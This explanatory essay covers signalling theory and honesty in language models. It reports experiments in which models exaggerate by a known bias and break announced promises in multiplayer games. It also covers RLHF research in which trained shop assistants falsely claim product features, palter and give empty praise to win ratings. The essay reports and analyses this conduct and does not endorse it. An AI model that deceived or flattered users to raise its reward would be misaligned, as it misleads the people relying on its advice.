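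They chose four models in advance: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. Including some further tests, they collected 39,569 messages. In place of a receiver, they trained a statistical program (the *decoder*) on these messages to estimate the state from what a model had written.

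The table compares how much the models revealed with the most an equilibrium allows. A score of 1 means the message reveals the state to within a twentieth of the scale, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages exclude Llama because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Most information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
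|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at the largest bias they still revealed about four and a half times as much as an equilibrium allows. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

The models usually announced the true value plus their bias. For a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, the message would be "0.62". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of this sum. If every message had followed the rule exactly, the last column would have stayed close to 1, because a receiver could subtract the bias. The fall to 0.815 suggests that either the models sometimes departed from the rule or the decoder lost some information.

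### Whether the models could have been strategic

The models might have revealed so much because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals it has.

Their first analysis was badly wrong because the decoder took the first number in each message and treated all such numbers alike. This had worked when the messages were plain numbers, but many of the new messages described intervals, so the decoder read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval solution in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder found only two intervals and an information score of 0.170. When they changed the decoder to handle each type of message separately, it found six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. Their original method for counting intervals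 also could never have found more than two.

A fitted decoder had misled the researchers, so they added a check that involves no fitting. It extracts the interval stated in a message and tests whether that interval matches one from the theory and contains the true state. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 ranged from 20 to 64%. The four older models almost never gave a correct interval.

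A model could get these answers by remembering the standard formula, or by producing plausible intervals for whatever number it is given. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore ran a control that told the models there were two more intervals than an equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly gave labels such as "Interval 9", which fitted the false number.

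This is good evidence that one model can sometimes detect an impossible instruction and find the right solution anyway, although it may have done so from memory. The experiment shows that the other reasoning models can fill in the details of a strategy once someone has described its form, but it doesn't show that they would think of the strategy themselves.

The models also had little reason to be vague. The decoder learns each model's code, so it can subtract a constant exaggeration and recover the state. A sender that fully reveals the state then has a loss of only b², where b is its bias. At a bias of 0.12, that is 0.014, compared with 0.050 for a sender that reports only which of the two equilibrium intervals contains the state. In 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, telling a model the number of intervals increased its loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the experiment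 can't show what the models would do if vagueness reduced their loss.

Their explanation assumes a receiver who has already worked out the code, but the prompt didn't tell the models to expect one. If the receiver takes messages literally, the sender's best strategy is to add b. The receiver then chooses exactly ω + b, which is ideal for the sender but off by b for the receiver. The models' messages could therefore come from a sender that expects the receiver to correct for the exaggeration, or from one that hopes to exploit a trusting receiver. An experiment whose only receiver is a statistical decoder can't distinguish between these.

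### Whether a transparent exaggeration is honest

If a family keeps its kitchen clock ten minutes fast, everyone in the house can tell the time from it as well as from an accurate clock, but a visitor who trusts it will be wrong by ten minutes. Similarly, if an adviser always reports a number 0.12 above the true state, "0.62" is an honest signal of 0.50 to a receiver who knows the bias and subtracts it. The same message is dishonest to a receiver who takes it at face value, because the state is 0.12 lower than she assumes.

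If "0.62" is a statement about the state, the model stated something false even though the prompt contained the right number. The statement could count as sincere only if adding the bias were an accepted convention, so that "0.62" meant 0.50, and nothing in the prompt established one. At a bias of 0.01, all but 0.5% of the stated numbers from the three versions of the prompt combined were close to the true value plus the bias. So almost all the numbers that models gave after being told that honesty was important must have been exaggerated too.

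The models conveyed far more than a strategic sender would, which is a reasonable defence of them if the receiver knows the bias, b. The experiment held b constant within each set of messages, so the decoder could learn it easily. But customers in a shop usually don't know the assistant's commission, and it may vary from jacket to jacket. If the bias is sometimes 0.01 and sometimes 0.12, "0.62" could describe a jacket of 0.61 or one of 0.50, and even an experienced buyer couldn't tell which. People who ask a language model for advice are in much the same position if training on human feedback has given it a bias that nobody has measured.

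### Broken promises

A sender can also announce what it will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models in six games with three to five players. Each prompt explained the rules, told the model to maximise its payout, and stated which actions it and the other players had publicly announced. The model then chose its action. Averaged over models and games, 56.6% of choices differed from the model's own announcement. The rate for individual models ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

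Shi and colleagues count any difference between announcement and action as a lie, even when it helps everyone. In one game, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. Suppose the model announces two fish and the others announce four each. If they all keep their word, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the model catches only one fish instead, it saves the lake and gets that fish, but it has broken its promise.

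They therefore sorted broken promises by their effects, assuming that the other players kept theirs. For each type, they measured how often models broke a promise in that way when they had the opportunity:

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| Helps the model without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the model and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group without benefiting the model | 27.7% |
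| Benefits neither | 19.3% |

The models were about half as likely to take a gain when it came at the group's expense as when it didn't. But they still broke public promises in ways that harmed others at a high rate, 38.4%.

The overall rate is harder to interpret. The experiment paired each situation with every announcement the model could have made, so the choice of a model that ignored its announcement would match only one of them. That model would break its promise half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options. Its average over the six games would be 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The overall average of 56.6% is lower, so announcements did influence some models to some extent. A high rate may therefore reflect indifference to the announcement rather than the use of a promise to mislead someone.

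The models' explanations partly support this reading. Shi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to rate the explanations for 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale of awareness. Just under half didn't mention the announcement. The proportion was about 83% for GPT-5-mini but 19% for Qwen3-235B, which more often acknowledged that it was changing course. These ratings are weak evidence about what the models had registered, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. In one published example, the explanation gives reasons for keeping the promise, but the recorded action breaks it.

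The most important difference between the two studies is who wrote the message. The advisers composed their own, whereas Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. A person might feel little obligation to keep a promise that someone else made in her name, so the two studies don't establish that models are honest about facts but dishonest about plans. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably also break their own, but they didn't test this.

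The rewards differed too. An adviser's payoff depended on the state and on how the receiver would interpret the message, and once a decoder learned the code, revealing messages raised that payoff. In the promise games, the models were prompted to maximise payoffs that depended only on the players' actions, so keeping a promise did not itself raise a model's payoff. Each game was also played only once, so breaking a promise could not harm a model's reputation.

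Free messages can still change what models do when they write the messages themselves and meet the same partner again. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small models play ten rounds of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. The models switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also made both players more likely to choose the action that gave them a good joint result. Much of the average improvement came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which switched actions in more than nine out of ten rounds without messages. The study measured how steady the play was, so it doesn't show whether the models did what their messages said they would.

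## When costs, checks or common interest keep signals honest

Biologists and economists have looked for arrangements that would make honesty benefit a sender like the biased assistant, which can't commit to being honest when messages cost nothing to send. They started with the cost of the signal itself.

### Handicaps and degrees

A peacock's large tail makes it harder for him to escape predators. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that this is why peahens can rely on it, since only the fittest males can cope with the largest tails. According to his *handicap principle*, when interests conflict, signals can stay honest only if they are costly. The idea was controversial until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 in which it worked.

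The economist Michael Spence had described the same mechanism in 1973. Employers can't see how able job applicants are, and every applicant would claim to be able if the claim cost nothing. Suppose a degree raises any applicant's earnings by 10 units, but the work it takes costs an able applicant 6 units and a less able one 14. Only able applicants will then get a degree, so employers can infer ability from it even if the course teaches nothing useful.

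In Spence's model, the signal costs some senders more than others. Huttegger and colleagues point out that a signal can also be honest if it costs every sender the same but some senders gain more from the receiver's response. The standard model of this second case is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in 1991.

### A request for water

According to legend, the poet Sir Philip Sidney, fatally wounded in battle, gave his water to another soldier whose need was greater. In the game, a donor has some water and a soldier related to her may or may not be thirsty. She can't see whether he is. He can ask for the water, at a cost c to himself, or stay silent. Suppose that:

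- The donor is sure to survive if she keeps the water, and survives with probability 0.8 if she gives it away.
- The soldier is sure to survive if he gets the water. Without it, he dies if he is thirsty and survives with probability 0.6 if he isn't.
- Their relatedness is 0.3, which means that each of them values the other's survival at 0.3 times their own.

The donor loses 0.2 by giving the water. If the soldier is thirsty, the water raises his chance of survival by 1, which is worth 0.3 to her, so she gains 0.1 overall. If he isn't thirsty, it raises his chance by only 0.4, which is worth 0.12 to her, so she loses 0.08 overall. She should therefore give only to a thirsty soldier.

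The soldier wants the water whether or not he is thirsty. If he isn't thirsty, he gains 0.4 and counts the donor's loss as 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the water is worth 0.34 to him. If he is thirsty, it is worth 0.94. When the donor gives to anyone who asks, the soldier therefore benefits from a false request unless asking takes more than 0.34 from him, and from a true request as long as asking takes less than 0.94.

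Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, give the general condition for honest requests as

a ≥ c + kd ≥ b,

where a and b are what the water adds to the survival of a thirsty and a non-thirsty soldier, d is what the donor loses by giving, and k is relatedness. Here a is 1, b is 0.4, d is 0.2 and k is 0.3.

Costs are necessary only because the non-thirsty soldier wants water that the donor would rather keep. If he survived with probability 0.95 without it, the water would add 0.05 to his own chances, but the reduction in the donor's chances would count as a loss of 0.06 to him. He wouldn't want the water, so his signal could be honest without a cost. Maynard Smith described this kind of case in an interview for Web of Stories, saying that asking benefits the soldier whenever giving the water benefits Sidney.

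Closer relatedness also removes the conflict. With the original survival chances and a relatedness above 0.5, the donor would want to give the soldier the water even if he weren't thirsty. The two then agree completely, but his request is useless because she would give him the water either way.

### What a liar would pay

To signal honestly in the original example, a thirsty soldier gives up at least 0.34 of the 0.94 that the water is worth to him. Because the donor cares about his survival, his loss counts as a loss of at least 0.102 to her, which is more than the 0.1 she gains by giving water to a thirsty soldier. She would therefore do slightly better if nobody could ask and she always kept the water.

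The cost of a false request to a soldier who isn't thirsty is what deters lying, not the cost a thirsty soldier bears. Suppose that false requests cost 0.35 and true ones are free. A soldier who isn't thirsty would then lose 0.01 overall by asking, so he stays silent, and a thirsty one keeps the full 0.94. The penalty keeps everyone honest although nobody ever incurs it. Honesty requires only that, given what a signal costs a soldier in his own state and what he gains from the response, he does better by asking when he is thirsty and staying silent when he isn't.

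Kane and Zollman describe a line of research in which the cost falls on dishonest signalling, including a 2001 paper on animal signals and human language by Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom. The idea suits language particularly well, because saying "I'm thirsty" takes no more effort when it is false than when it is true. Any extra cost of lying therefore has to come from what happens afterwards.

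This correction also changes how to read measurements of animal signals. Kane and Zollman cite several studies that found no significant signal cost, including studies of crowing roosters and begging nestlings, and one study of begging that found a high cost. Low signal costs count against Zahavi's original principle, but they don't show that lying would have a low cost, because the cost of an honest signal can differ from the cost of a dishonest one. *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) cites an experiment with blue jays that varied the cost directly. Signals stayed honest when the cost was high but not when it was low.

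If true requests do cost something, the result depends on how the cost is applied. Kane and Zollman subtract it from the soldier's chance of survival. Catteeuw and Manderick, in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, instead multiply his chance of survival by 1 − c. With the example's numbers, a false request still benefits the soldier unless c is above 0.34. But a thirsty soldier who has asked survives with probability 1 − c even if he gets the water, so giving it to him is worth only 0.3(1 − c) to the donor. That exceeds the 0.2 she loses only if c is below 0.333. No cost is both high enough to deter false requests and low enough for the donor to respond, so honest requests can't be stable in this version. Penalising only false requests would avoid the problem.

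### Stable but hard to reach

Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if rare mutants can't spread in a population that already uses it. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, object that stability doesn't explain how the population came to use the strategy. To find out, they look at an outcome's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting populations that evolve towards it.

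Huttegger and Zollman used the replicator dynamics, as in the evolutionary models of Lewis's game, to study versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which honest signalling was the only evolutionarily stable outcome. Populations were still more likely to end in pooling, with no signals. In some cases, fewer than 20% of random starting populations reached honest signalling. Huttegger and Zollman conclude that the handicap explanation accounts for why honesty lasts but raises the puzzle of how it began.

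Bergstrom and Lachmann showed in 1997 that both sides may prefer pooling, which is one reason to expect it. Suppose that the soldier is thirsty half the time and a request costs 0.35. If the donor always gives without being asked, the soldier's average payoff is 1.24 and the donor's is 1.10. With honest requests, the soldier's is about 0.90 and the donor's about 1.09. In this example, a donor who can't tell whether the soldier is thirsty does better to give if the probability of thirst is above 4/9 and to keep the water if it is below.

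Kane and Zollman tested how general the problem is. They drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which interests conflicted and honest signalling was an equilibrium, and ran each one from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any populations evolved honest signalling. Honest signalling was more likely to evolve when the signal's cost was very close to the minimum that deters lying.

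They then looked at signals whose cost is too low to keep everyone honest. These can support a *hybrid equilibrium*, in which needy senders always signal, the others sometimes do, and receivers sometimes respond. In the example, suppose the soldier is thirsty 20% of the time and a request costs 0.17. Out of 100 soldiers, all 20 thirsty ones ask, and so do 25 of the 80 who aren't thirsty. Thirsty soldiers then make 20 of the 45 requests, which leaves the donor indifferent between giving and keeping. She gives half the time. The average gain from a false request is then 0.17, the same as its cost, so soldiers who aren't thirsty are indifferent between asking and not asking.

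If more soldiers lied, the donor would stop giving, and if fewer lied, she would give more often and soldiers would gain by lying. In the replicator dynamics, the shares of liars and of responsive donors can circle around this point without settling on it.

The table shows the main outcomes that can persist in the worked example when the cost is subtracted from survival.

| Cost of any request | Thirst less likely than 44% | Thirst more likely than 44% |
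|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Partly honest requests, or no requests and no giving | No requests, and the donor always gives |
| 0.34 to 0.94 | Honest requests, or no requests and no giving | Honest requests, or no requests and the donor always gives |

Random games with a hybrid equilibrium were much more likely to evolve to it than the earlier games were to reach full honesty. To compare the two directly, Kane and Zollman gave senders two signals, one costlier than the other. In the vast majority of 1,000 random games, the hybrid equilibrium with the less costly signal was more likely to evolve than honest signalling with the costlier one. Honest signalling was more likely only when both signals cost very little.

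These simulations had no mutation, and because their parameters were random, they don't show how common each situation is in nature. They also compared the handicap with only one alternative, so they aren't evidence against honesty that depends on penalties for lying. The replicator dynamics assumes a very large population, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an analysis of finite populations in which honest signalling was less stable in smaller ones.

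### Learners in the Sidney game

Catteeuw and Manderick asked whether individuals could learn honest signalling within their lifetimes. Their agents updated payoff estimates using *Q-learning*, as Condorelli and Furlan's learners did, and chose at random 1% of the time.

In each population, 100 agents each played an average of 10,000 games as sender and 10,000 as donor against random partners. Half the senders were needy. Donors who gave survived with probability 0.8, and so did healthy senders who got nothing. Catteeuw and Manderick varied the signal's cost and the players' relatedness from 0 to 1, and averaged 100 simulations for each combination.

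Honest signalling was evolutionarily stable over a wide range of costs and relatedness, but learners adopted it only in a small part of that range, near a cost of 0.15 and a relatedness of 0.24. In much of the rest, senders stayed silent and donors gave to everyone. Honest signalling never emerged where another equilibrium was better for one side and no worse for the other. It did emerge where it was the only equilibrium without such an alternative.

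Learners also communicated in some games where honesty wasn't stable, mostly when the signal's cost was below 0.15 and relatedness was between 0.2 and 0.3. At a cost of 0.1 and relatedness of 0.25, needy senders almost always signalled and healthy ones bluffed about half the time. Donors gave after about 90% of signals and never without one. These learners were only partly honest, much like the populations in a hybrid equilibrium.

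Lowering relatedness from about 0.3 to 0.2 reduced bluffing when the cost was 0.05, even though it increased the conflict of interest. A donor who cares less about the sender has less reason to tolerate false requests. When relatedness fell slightly further, donors stopped giving and communication ended. Catteeuw and Manderick's honesty score doesn't directly show the end of communication, because it counts a healthy sender who stays silent and gets nothing as honest. A population that never communicates therefore scores 50%.

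The soldier's case falls outside the simulated games because he survives with probability 0.6, rather than 0.8, when he isn't thirsty. If the cost is charged as it was in those games, honesty can't be stable in his case. If he is thirsty half the time, giving without a request is an equilibrium, and the simulation results suggest that learners would probably reach it.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also used Q-learning, but with pairs of agents who played each other for 500 rounds, acting at random in the first 50. The sender could stay silent, send a weak signal at a cost of 0.25 or send a strong one at a cost of 0.75. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of three sets of values. The table shows how often each agent learned its most common strategy under the best learning settings.

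| Relatedness | Non-thirsty sender's survival without water | Donor's survival after giving | Sender never signals | Donor's most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83.3% | Always keep, 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 46.1% | Always give, 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 82.4% | Always give, 48.2% |

They conclude that the game gives senders no incentive to signal honestly, and that in most cases the best outcome is for the donor to give without a signal. Giving was the donor's most common strategy in two of the three sets of values. But the combination of a silent sender and a donor who always gives appeared in at most 46.1% of runs with the second set and 48.2% with the third.

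The bigger problem is that these agents never had a reason to report anything, because a reliable signal could not have improved any donor's decision. With the first set of values, the donor loses 0.8 by giving away water and gains only 0.5 by saving a thirsty relative, so she should always keep it. With the other two sets, she should always give it. The sender was also either always thirsty or never thirsty within a run.

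The study's argument that signalling never benefits the sender also compares the sender's payoffs while holding the donor's action fixed, but in an honest equilibrium the sender signals because the donor's action depends on the signal. The study supports the narrower claim that learners can come to share without requests when the donor would want to give anyway. In the soldier's case, that requires the probability of thirst to be above 44%.

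### Punishment and reputation

The risk of later punishment can deter lying even when sending a signal does the sender no harm. Suppose the soldier can ask for water without harming himself, but the donor sometimes discovers whether he was thirsty and punishes a false request. A lie is worth 0.34 to him, so the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed 0.34 to deter him. If the donor catches half of all lies, the penalty must be more than 0.68. Even a penalty that takes away his entire chance of survival, which is worth 1, deters him only if she catches more than 34% of lies.

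The check also has to distinguish true requests from false ones. If the donor punished both equally often, the expected penalty would again be a handicap that honest senders had to bear. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite work by Catteeuw, The Anh Han and Manderick in which punishment could promote honest signalling. But if punishing takes effort, the donor needs her own reason to do it.

When honesty depends on reputation, the penalty for lying is the loss of future trust. Suppose the soldier is thirsty in 20% of rounds, payoffs add up over rounds, and a donor who discovers one lie never responds to him again. He then loses 0.94 in each later round when he is thirsty, or 0.188 per round on average. If every lie is discovered, he loses more than the 0.34 he gains from a lie as long as he expects at least two more rounds. If only half of lies are discovered, he needs to expect about four. The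 donor also has to remember him and doubt what known liars say, which children seem to learn only at around age four.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite experiments in which reinforcement learners gave up short-term gains to keep a good reputation. Those experiments were about cooperation in general, so they support the reputation mechanism but don't show that it makes messages truthful.

### What training would have to reproduce

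Developers who want honesty to emerge from training have to create conditions where honesty benefits the agent. The facts must vary during training, and the receiver's best response must vary with them. Otherwise the agent is in the same position as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's senders, and neither its silence nor its messages are evidence of whether it would be honest.

In every state where a false report would bring a better response, it must also lose more than it gains. For a penalty that depends on detection, this means that

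probability of detection × penalty > gain from the lie.

A penalty for being caught can't deter false claims that nobody can check, because the probability of detection is zero. The penalty has to depend on whether the report is true. Penalizing every confident answer, for example, would also penalize correct ones, and it would encourage honesty only if the agent benefited more from expressing confidence when it was right.

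Receivers must also be able to change their response. In the hybrid equilibrium, lying stays limited because the donor gives less often when too many requests are false. A reward model fixed during training can't adjust in this way. If it scores some kind of message too highly, the agent can send that kind of message in every state without its score falling.

Finally, training has to produce honesty as well as sustain it. The populations in these simulations started from random strategies or learned from scratch, and they often settled on silence or partial honesty. A language model starts with habits from human text, many of them truthful, so it may start closer to an honest equilibrium. None of the simulations tested such a start, and it would help only if the reward made that equilibrium stable.

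## How human feedback can reward sounding sincere

In RLHF, the rater is the receiver, and she responds to a message by scoring it. She reads a chatbot's claim that a jacket is waterproof, finds the answer clear and friendly, and rates it before anyone has worn the jacket in the rain. The qualities that impressed her therefore affect what the chatbot later tells customers.

### What the rater can't see

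Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's chatbot answers customers who hope a jacket is waterproof. Raters like a confident "yes" and give it 0.9 whether or not it is true. They give an honest "no" only 0.4 because it is disappointing. The true answer scores best when the jacket is waterproof, but when it isn't, a false "yes" earns more than twice as much as the truth. Training therefore pushes the chatbot toward pooling, where it says "yes" about every jacket.

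If three in ten jackets are waterproof, an honest chatbot would get an average rating of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, while one that always says "yes" would get 0.9. A customer who believes the chatbot would choose correctly every time with the honest one, but only three times in ten with the one that always says "yes". Someone who looked only at the ratings would think the change from the first to the second was a large improvement.

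If the rater discovers a false "yes" with probability q and then deducts d from its score, a false "yes" averages 0.9 − qd, so an honest answer about an ordinary jacket scores higher only if qd is greater than 0.5. If she discovers half of the false answers, she has to deduct more than a full point. If scores can't go below zero, the largest possible deduction is 0.9, and she has to discover more than 56% of them. If she discovers only one in ten, a false "yes" still averages 0.81 even with that deduction.

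Even a mild preference for good news among raters can produce this result. Under the usual formula for reward models, a lead of 0.5 means that a rater would prefer the false "yes" to the honest "no" about 62% of the time. Training can then make the chatbot give the false "yes" almost every time.

### How training amplifies a small preference

In practice, the penalty for straying from the original model stops the chatbot from saying "yes" every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how far training shifts the balance between "yes" and other answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

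Suppose the original chatbot falsely said "yes" about 20% of ordinary jackets. With a reward gap of 0.5, that rate rises to 75% at β = 5 and 97% at β = 10. If the original rate was 1%, it rises to 11% and 60% instead. Starting with a more truthful chatbot therefore slows the change but doesn't prevent it.

For any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't show, Shapira and colleagues' result gives the change in its frequency as

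p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here p is the original frequency, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers that show the behaviour, m₀ is the same average among the other answers, and Z is the average among all answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. When β is small, this means answers with the behaviour score higher on average.

When β is large, the outcome of training depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose honest answers always score 0.6, while one in ten false answers is charming enough to score 1.0 and the rest score 0.4. False answers then average only 0.46. If they start at 20% of all answers, gentle training at β = 1 reduces them to 18%, but training at β = 10 raises them to 58%. A developer who tried β = 1 first could conclude from the result that the reward was safe.

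A related method leaves the model unchanged but generates several answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one. In the shop example, a false "yes" always outscores an honest "no". If the chatbot gives the false answer 20% of the time, 59% of customers would see it when the chatbot generates four answers, and 89% would see it when the chatbot generates ten.

According to Shapira and colleagues, this kind of optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create one. The bias comes from the preference data, for example when raters favour answers that agree with them. In their experiments, the reward was often higher for answers that agreed with a false belief, and these differences in reward changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

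### Frankfurt's bullshitter

A salesperson who lies about whether a jacket is waterproof has to keep track of the truth, because she wants the customer to believe the opposite of what she believes. The bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* doesn't keep track of the truth, because he only wants to make an impression. Frankfurt thought this made bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

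DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies this idea to RLHF. He argues that raters reward perceived sincerity, so models learn to sound as if they know the answer whether or not they have any basis for it. In one of his examples, a chatbot tells a customer her package should arrive in three to five business days, although it has no access to shipping records. On his account, a process produces bullshit if it rewards assertions for being convincing regardless of their accuracy, and he doesn't attribute an intention to the chatbot.

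His claim that truth has no effect on the reward is too strong, because raters notice some mistakes. In the shop example, q is rarely exactly zero. His argument fits best where raters can't check anything, and he supports it with reasoning and examples rather than an experiment.

He also explains how a model can have accurate confidence estimates and still mislead people. Suppose a model gives itself a 70% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and gets 35 right, so its estimates match its accuracy. If it answers every question with "The answer is X", a user who takes that as certainty will be misled 15 times.

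Hicks and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply Frankfurt's term more widely. They describe the overall activity of language models as bullshit because the models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs. If that is true of every model, researchers need a measure that comes in degrees to tell whether training makes the problem worse.

### Measuring indifference to truth

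Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose one, called the Bullshit Index. For each statement, they estimate the probability p that the model assigns to its being true, which serves as the model's belief. They then record whether the model claimed that the statement was true. The index is

1 − |r|, where r = (μ_yes − μ_no)/σ × √(s(1 − s)).

In this formula, r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. μ_yes and μ_no are the average beliefs for statements the model claimed were true and false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and s is the share of statements it claimed were true.

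Suppose a chatbot gives four jackets probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of being waterproof. The standard deviation of these beliefs is about 0.316. If it calls the first two jackets waterproof and the others ordinary, its average belief is 0.8 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second, so r is (0.6/0.316) × 0.5, or about 0.95, and the index is about 0.05. The table shows this case and some others.

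| Beliefs for the jackets it calls waterproof | Correlation r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| All four | Undefined | Undefined |

A chatbot that consistently claims the opposite of what it believes gets the same low index as a sincere one, because it isn't indifferent to the truth. Liang and colleagues therefore also look at the sign of r.

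The index has two weaknesses that matter for the shop example. It is undefined for a chatbot that says "yes" to everything, even though that chatbot's claims don't depend on its beliefs at all. It also rises if a chatbot just becomes less cautious. In the second row of the table, the chatbot still says "yes" to the jackets it thinks are most likely to be waterproof, but it now includes jackets it gives a probability of only 0.3, and its index rises from 0.05 to 0.27.

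### The Marketplace experiment

Liang and colleagues used this index to study assistants in a simulated online shop. A shopper sees only the prices of three products, such as televisions, and must choose one. She needs a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant's prompt lists each product's features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the prompt indicated that the cheapest product had the feature, indicated that it didn't, or left this unspecified. They varied the cheapest product's description because the shopper would be happiest to find the feature there, which gives the assistant a reason to say the product has it.

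The assistants were two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the feedback in place of people. It played the shopper, decided what to buy, and chose which of two conversations it preferred. The training used 10,000 such comparisons. The simulated shopper gave its preference before finding out whether the product had the feature, so it could judge the assistant's claim only by how the claim came across. This makes the set-up close to the shop example with q = 0.

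The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Assistant's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed similarly. When the feature was unspecified, its unsupported claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1%, and when the feature was absent, its false claims rose from 18.8% to 70.9%.

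These figures also show how much information a "yes" carried. The three versions were equally common, so before the assistant answered, there was a one in three chance that its prompt listed the feature. A "yes" from Llama-3-8b raised this chance to 73% before RLHF, but to only 39% afterwards. Shoppers therefore learned almost nothing from a "yes" after RLHF, although the model hadn't reached complete pooling.

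After RLHF, the assistant was much less likely to say that the product lacked the feature, but this answer remained as reliable as before. It matched the assistant's information 75% of the time before RLHF and 79% afterwards. The biased sender in Crawford and Sobel's game was also more informative when he criticised a jacket than when he praised it.

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increases deceptive claims more when the assistant doesn't know whether a feature is present than when it knows the feature is absent. This is true in percentage points, with a rise of 64 when the assistant doesn't know and 56 when it does. But the relative increase is larger when the assistant knows, because deceptive claims became nearly six times as common in that case and about four times as common in the other.

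During training, the simulated shoppers became more satisfied with the assistants, while a measure of how well the shoppers had done fell sharply. The measure was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product without the feature. If the product had the feature, the measure was the lowest price of any product with the feature divided by the price she paid. With Llama-2-7b, the average eventually fell below zero, so the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing.

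The trained assistants also misled shoppers without making false statements, which Liang and colleagues call *paltering*. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly named the two models with one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that its filter type was unspecified. RLHF also increased unverified claims, vague qualifiers and empty praise. The increases were much larger in the shop than in scenarios about other products and services.

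These results about style are less certain than the counts of claims. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did the labelling. Liang and colleagues also asked people to label the same kinds of language in 30 scenarios, and the labellers agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance. The model's label matched the majority's in 70 to 90% of cases.

A simulated shopper may also respond differently from a person. Liang and colleagues cite research in which AI feedback led to results similar to those from human feedback, but this doesn't establish whether a person would trust an unsupported claim as readily as Llama-3.1-70B did. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to say "yes" when its rater can't check the answer and likes good news, but it didn't measure how often human raters are in that position.

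### Whether the model still knew the truth

Although the trained assistants claimed missing features, Liang and colleagues think RLHF mostly hadn't confused them about whether the features existed. The researchers asked each model directly whether the product had the feature, allowing only "yes" or "no", and estimated its belief from the probability of the first token of its answer. After RLHF, the models claimed features much more often even when their estimated belief was low, and the Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665.

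Part of this rise could come from the second weakness of the index, since the trained models answered "yes" much more often. But the data don't fit a drop in caution alone. A model that had only become less cautious would start by claiming the features to which it gave the highest probability, whereas these models made many more claims even when they gave the feature a low probability.

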